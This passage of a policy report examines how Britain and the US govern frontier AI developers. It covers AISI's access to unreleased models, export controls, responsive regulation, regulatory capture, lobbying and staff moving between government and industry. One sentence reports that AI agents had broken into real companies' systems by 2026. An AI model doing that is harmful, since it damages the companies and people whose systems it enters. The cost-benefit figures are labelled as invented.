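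| The developer offers the model only to US organisations, as with Mythos 5.1 | Very little, unless the law penalises the developer's other British products | The developer would probably obey US law and accept the penalty or leave |
| An American developer uses the model only internally | Very little; British officials may not know the model exists | The same |
| Google DeepMind develops the model in London | Regulate the work directly, including before release | Google would face conflicting duties because its parent company is American |

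The main weakness of a law requiring tests before a British launch is that it would not apply to models that aren't launched in Britain, as Mythos 5.1 wasn't in September. Parliament could go further and require any company selling one frontier model in Britain to give AISI early access to all its others. That would put real pressure on Anthropic, but the only penalty large enough to matter might be suspending products that British businesses already rely on. Ministers would be reluctant to do that over a single model. They would also have to consider American retaliation, because Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American technology companies.

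The European Union's experience is a warning for Britain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market and fine their developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, but ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, without Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This wasn't a direct test of the AI Act, because ENISA doesn't enforce it. But even with the Act and a much larger market than Britain's, the EU did not get the newest model for its cybersecurity agency.

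### When Washington says no

A British law would help most against the kind of informal request that Politico reported. A company that wanted to cooperate with AISI could tell the White House that British law required it to. One that preferred to refuse would have to weigh the White House's displeasure against a fine or a delayed launch, whereas in September it faced almost no penalty for refusing AISI.

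A binding export control is much harder to overcome. Breaking American export law can mean prison, and most of what these companies own is in the United States, so they would almost certainly obey it. AISI couldn't easily get round such a control by sending its staff to San Francisco because, according to Business Standard, the restriction in June covered any foreign national. British legislators could exempt companies that were legally unable to share a model, but then the law would not secure access when an export control applied. Without that exemption, the company would probably withdraw the product from Britain.

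Apple faced a similar conflict in 2025, after the Home Office reportedly ordered it to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead of creating a means of access. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though the press later reported a second, narrower order. American pressure seems to have changed what Britain asked for, even though a British statute supported the original demand.

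An agreement between the two governments would deal with this problem more directly. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. They also want officials to list the loss of frontier AI on national risk registers and to run more frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". Local copies would help keep British services running, but AISI would still need American cooperation to test a model before release.

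Such an agreement has a precedent. American law used to prevent technology companies from giving the contents of customers' messages directly to British police. A treaty-like agreement between the two governments, in force since 2022, removed that obstacle for serious criminal investigations. A similar agreement on AI could let AISI and its American counterpart test models at the same time, with limits on who sees the results. A president could still withdraw from it, but he would have to do so openly, which would give Britain more warning than it had in September.

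To make its access reasonably secure, Britain would need both a law requiring companies to provide their models and an agreement with the United States that made an American prohibition less likely. By early December 2026 the government had announced neither. On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said he had discussed AI's risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but 10 Downing Street mentioned no duty to provide models. Four days later King Charles and several AI companies published ten principles, including that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The principles were not intended to prescribe a system of regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

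## Does close engagement improve the rules or let companies shape them?

Governments have to work closely with frontier developers because much of what officials need to know about a model exists only inside the company that trained it. This also gives companies many chances to influence the rules. Whether the public benefits depends mostly on the government's ability to penalise companies that won't cooperate, and on the ability of people with no stake in the company to see and challenge what the two sides agree. The UK government and the US federal government are weak on both counts.

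### What companies know

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a careful case for cooperation. They assume that nobody understands the risks of frontier models well, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. Legislators who write detailed rules in those conditions will often require the wrong things. If a law names a particular test, companies may keep running it long after better tests exist, and treat passing it as all they have to do.

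They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. So instead of self-regulation, they want governments to begin with broad but binding principles, and to have regulators and independent bodies watch closely how companies apply them. A regulator can often tell whether a company's safety plan is good enough before being able to write a better one. Governments would also build expertise quickly so that the rules can become more specific.

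Some changes that companies won in 2024 fit this account, such as NIST's allowance for open models and California's more flexible testing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also trusted AISI enough to give it deeper access to their safeguards than it could easily have demanded. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

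But Schuett and colleagues would have governments impose a legal duty on companies before starting talks with them. Britain instead started with talks and gave its five AI principles no statutory force.

### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

The best-known theory of how to combine cooperation with force is more than thirty years old. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, argued in 1992 that regulators do best when they mix persuasion and sanctions, and choose between them according to how a company behaves. Their usual picture is a pyramid, because the regulator should use the lowest level most and the highest level least:

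1. The regulator talks to the company and tries to persuade it.
2. It sends a formal warning.
3. It imposes a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. It seeks a criminal prosecution.
5. It suspends the company's licence.
6. It takes the licence away.

A regulator that finds a fault starts with the mildest measure, moves to stronger ones if the company doesn't fix it, and eases off once it does. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that the presumption favours milder measures until they fail, because they are cheaper and less coercive.

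The upper levels matter even if nobody uses them. Some companies break a rule because they misunderstood it or lack the skill to follow it, and an explanation is enough. Others break it because doing so is profitable. A regulator often can't tell which kind of company it is facing. If it starts with a fine, it may turn a well-meaning company into a hostile one that hides its mistakes. If it can only persuade, the company that breaks rules for profit will ignore it, and the well-meaning one will notice that it is paying for precautions its competitor skips. Ayres and Braithwaite called the threat at the top the "benign big gun" because a regulator that has one can rely on persuasion.

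Britain's audits of recruitment tools followed this pattern, backed by the Information Commissioner's power to fine companies. AISI and CAISI work almost entirely on the first level. California can go as far as a fine or a lawsuit. Neither the UK nor the US has a regulator that can suspend a frontier developer's right to sell a model because it is unsafe.

In June 2026, the US government imposed something close to a regulator's harshest penalty when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. Companies learn little from such a penalty about which safety practices would have avoided it.

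Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, concedes that the tough enforcement at the top of the pyramid is expensive and requires a capable state. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and thinks regulating AI could cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. It suggests charging the industry fees or levies, as drug companies and banks already pay.

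Escalating enforcement one level at a time can also be too slow. Baldwin and Black (2008) point out in *Really responsive regulation* that a regulator dealing with a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the upper levels. A warning letter cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so the regulator needs to be able to use its strongest power before the release.

### What a delay costs, with invented numbers

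Suppose a company's tests show, a week before launch, that its new model would help someone attack a power station. Fixing the problem would take a month. Every figure in this example is invented except the $1 million fine, which is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The delay would cost the company $60 million in profit. If it launches on time, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will discover that it ignored its own tests, and it would lose $100 million in business. The expected loss from launching is $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will launch.

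More generally, such a company launches whenever p × (R + F) is less than C, where p is the chance of discovery, R is the damage to its reputation, F is the fine and C is the cost of the delay. The table changes one or two of these values at a time.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected loss from launching | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 10% | $100m | $10m | $60m | Launch |
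| Fine of $1m | 10% | $101m | $10.1m | $60m | Launch |
| Fine of $1m, with independent audits | 40% | $101m | $40.4m | $60m | Launch |
| Fine of $100m, no audits | 10% | $200m | $20m | $60m | Launch |
| Fine of $100m, with independent audits | 40% | $200m | $80m | $60m | Delay |
| No fine, with audits, and competitors must fix the same problem | 40% | $100m | $40m | $20m | Delay |

The $1 million fine barely affects the company's choice. Audits affect it much more, because they make both the fine and the damage to the company's reputation more likely. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make delay the cheaper choice without audits, but only $50 million with them.

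In the last row, the company loses less by waiting because its competitors have to wait too. This is one honest reason for a developer to ask for regulation. It may want to be careful but stand to lose too much by being careful alone, which was roughly Anthropic's argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Their staff care about what the models do, and a real attack on a power station could cost the developer far more than $100 million. But the company's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone who loses electricity, unless a court or regulator makes the company count it. If a government could hold back the launch, most of this calculation would be unnecessary, because the company would face the delay whether or not it fixed the model and so might as well fix it.

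### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, splits this into an outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. Capture requires both, so it doesn't include a good rule that a company persuaded officials to adopt or a bad rule that ministers came up with themselves.

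Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that make it likely, and frontier AI meets all of them: the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The paper says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the people with the expertise, who are "not disinterested".

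Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including one group interview. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One was a current congressional staffer and another a former one. Four interviews were with Europeans, including one in Britain. The researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

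| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives use private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies provide researchers with money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
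| Status | Officials defer to famous or technically skilled people | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies and their investors fund politicians | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. No binding rules on general-purpose AI were being enforced, so there was little to capture. Most said they feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture raised most often in public arguments.

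The study identifies possible channels of influence well but measures their strength poorly. Its seventeen interviews record what people outside the companies believed in early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 and before large amounts of AI money reached congressional elections. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the companies' influence as a significant threat to the rule of law.

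### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting topped the interviewees' list, and the safety framework shows why it is hard to judge. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Companies then committed at Seoul to produce similar documents, and SB 53 later required them of large developers. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had already worried that such company policies were setting the terms for regulation.

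The innocent explanation is that someone had a good idea and others copied it. Governments had nothing better available, and a framework is far more useful than a vague promise. But the same law can also suit companies, because requiring what they already do costs them little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may like to see their existing practices become rules, since they then avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

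The same staffer thought companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more and can produce more figures, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A debate about which hacking test to use can easily crowd out the question of who should be allowed to stop a release.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Civil society groups had 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. This suggests that companies do not win arguments by overwhelming officials with technical material in their written comments.

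This is decent evidence that companies do not overwhelm the government through written comments. It is much weaker evidence about private meetings, where nobody counts citations. Trade associations also cited law and government documents more often than their members did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. Officials can also read a well-sourced comment and ignore it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

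### Lobbying and elections

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more than ever before, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that Apple also set a record. Meta spent the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

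| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Apple | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

The headline figure of $7.5 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, a gap Infobae attributes to different accounting methods. The trend is clearer than the total, since OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending in the first half of the year and Anthropic had nearly tripled it, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

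Much of this money had little to do with frontier safety. Anthropic's subjects included children's safety online, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's included tests of models' hacking ability, safety oversight, copyright and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. The request for antitrust protection is hard to judge from outside, because developers may need the protection to warn each other about a dangerous flaw but could also abuse it to agree not to compete. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the declared sums and subjects don't show whether any decision changed or which side a company took.

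The companies and their investors spent far more on the 2026 congressional elections, and they spent it on both sides. Leading the Future, the network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants lighter federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit which, as WYSU (2026) reports, opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards in their place. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

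| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate looks better than it was, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely fought general election races. Most of the Republicans backed by AI groups in riskier races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

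The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his House race with Public First's help. Fortune (2026) had concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

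Election results may not show Leading the Future's main effect, because a legislator who watched what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, told Wired that the group was trying to intimidate lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety", a remark quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future's spokesperson described its work differently in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), saying it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

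Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to the press in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. That was not true, according to the election figures, but Public First's money also comes partly from a frontier developer. A voter who wanted stricter rules with no AI company behind them therefore had few large organisations to turn to.

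### People who change sides

Staff move in both directions between governments and developers. The testing institutes could hardly work without hiring from developers, because they would know much less about the models they test. Jade Leung, AISI's first chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had led a safety team at OpenAI.

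The moves out of government are more worrying. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October. Britain's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for them, and he said he would give the pay to charity. Wei and colleagues cite a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums.

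None of this shows that anyone did a company a favour. The risk is that officials who expect to apply for a job at a developer in two years may avoid antagonising it while still in government, perhaps without noticing. The experts disagreed about how serious this was in 2024, but several expected it to get worse once there were rules to interpret.

Governments can reduce the risk without excluding experienced people. Ian Hogarth, for example, agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building foundation models when he became chair of Britain's taskforce in 2023. Making officials wait longer before joining a company whose models they have tested would also help, though it would make recruitment harder for institutes that pay less than the labs.

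### What Britain's records leave out

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry gives a date, a name and a few words about the purpose, but no minutes, so a reader can learn that a minister met OpenAI to discuss AI but not what OpenAI asked for. The lists cover only ministers and the most senior officials, so they leave out nearly all of the AISI staff who deal with developers every week.

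Britain also has no equivalent of the American spending figures. Its lobbying register covers consultants who lobby ministers for paying clients. A developer's own employees don't have to register, and nobody has to disclose how much they spent on lobbying.

There is a public account of one early meeting, on 24 May 2023, when Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together in Downing Street.

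Someone could still use the quarterly lists to compare companies' access to ministers with that of unions, charities and universities. Campaigners did this in Brussels. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. A lopsided count would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove capture, because a government preparing rules for a handful of developers will naturally talk to them a lot.

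### Who is missing

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, organised the letter. The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies that built it helped to shape the rules. They wanted more attention to present harms, such as unfair dismissal by algorithm, and less to speculation about distant catastrophes.

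The second complaint, that the summit's interest in loss of control was a distraction, now looks weaker than the first, because by 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. But someone worried about dangerous hacking models still has reason to want a hospital manager or a union to take part in the summit. Officials did hold public events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others, but attending one gave people far less influence than helping to settle the agreement on testing would have.

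The University of Edinburgh's Futures Institute argues that narrowing the range of expertise applied to a dangerous technology has never made it safer. As a remedy, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* suggests that the new safety institutes study ways to bring citizens' views into AI development, including citizens' assemblies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised AISI's tests in *Safety first?*, published in May 2024. Evaluators told its researchers that existing tests suited companies better than the public or regulators, because companies look first at performance and at failures that could embarrass them. The tests were especially poor at measuring effects on minorities. A developer could also give AISI one version of a model and build its products on another.

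AISI has answered part of this by testing safeguards separately and publishing some awkward results. But ministers have since removed bias from AISI's list of risks, and people who might lose a job or a loan because of a biased model had no formal say in that decision. A useful test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is whether the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overturned.

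The Ada Lovelace Institute later included who decides what "safe AI" means among five tests for a British AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Its research suggests the public would decide differently from ministers. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that people favour stricter, binding controls.

### Giving outsiders a seat

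Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulation would go wrong if it remained a private conversation between a regulator and a company. They proposed a remedy called tripartism, which would give a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations, and go to court when the regulator fails to enforce the law. Braithwaite still argues that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power".

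Similarly, trade unions in British workplaces can appoint safety representatives, who have a legal right to inspect the workplace and see relevant documents. If AI testing worked like this, representatives of hospitals, unions or consumers would read AISI's findings in confidence and attend the meetings where officials and a developer agree what to fix. Some would need security clearance. The representatives couldn't publish a working attack, but they could say that AISI had found a serious problem and that the company had launched anyway.

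The main objection is that public-interest groups have interests too. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and questions whether giving some of them powers would serve the general welfare. In AI, for example, Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety nonprofits, led an early investment in Anthropic, and SaferAI graded companies' frameworks after helping one of them write its own. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to make the seat contestable, so that a rival group could take it from one that had grown too close to the company. That is better than having no group in the seat, provided that every group has to publish its funding.

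*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise private organisations to set standards and certify AI developers. Developers would join voluntarily and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. The paper argues in part that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups besides AI companies. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media, for example, could lobby it to hold the technology back to protect their livelihoods.

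This warning about central regulators is fair, but the same weakness is worse in private regulators when developers can choose between them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their products and could shop around for a higher rating. A private certifier would need a government body that could inspect its work and withdraw its authorisation, and that body would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare the government from needing.

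Ayres and Braithwaite's own version of shared governance, "enforced self-regulation", is closer to what California has done. Under this model, a company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them is an offence. SB 53 includes the first and last of these steps but not government approval, which would let a regulator reject a weak plan.

### Telling capture from learning

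When a government changes a rule after talking to companies, outsiders can't tell from the change alone whether officials learned something or gave in. Tran and colleagues repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what one group wanted doesn't by itself establish capture. Outsiders also need to know how the match came about.

| What to look for | Points to learning | Points to capture |
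|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | Officials publish evidence that others can check | Officials give no reason, or repeat a company's claim |
| Who else wanted the change | Experts with nothing to gain also asked for it | Only the companies that benefit asked for it |
| The pattern over time | Some changes add duties that companies opposed | Nearly every change makes duties lighter |
| New evidence | Officials tighten a rule when it fails | The rule stays until companies agree to change it |
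| Personal interests | Officials declare them and step aside | Officials decide matters affecting a likely employer |

NIST's allowance for open models looks like an improvement by the criteria in this table, because a trade association and an independent research group both asked for it and the reason was obvious. The removal of independent audits from SB 53 suggests company influence, since it favoured the companies and went against the disinterested advice of the governor's own expert group, which had recommended outside assessment. That doesn't prove the companies caused the change, because Wiener needed Newsom's signature after the earlier veto and may have dropped the audits to get it.

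Accusations of capture need checking in the same way, because companies and their investors make them too. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests crying "capture" to oppose regulation altogether. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by scaring people. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The law does contain this exemption, so the claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush start-ups is weak. Anthropic may still gain from rules that reward the kind of safety work it already does. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), the company says good policy means "flexible regulation" that lets people enjoy AI's benefits.

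Officials, including Narayan and Kelly, usually reply that close engagement gets results, and AISI's findings on Mythos Preview support them. That reply is less convincing as an explanation for why Britain still has no frontier AI law. The lack of a law suits the developers, but ministers may have chosen it without any lobbying, because they wanted investment and feared Washington. The unpublished draft of Labour's bill, the advice ministers received on it and the notes of their meetings with the companies would show whether lobbying influenced them.
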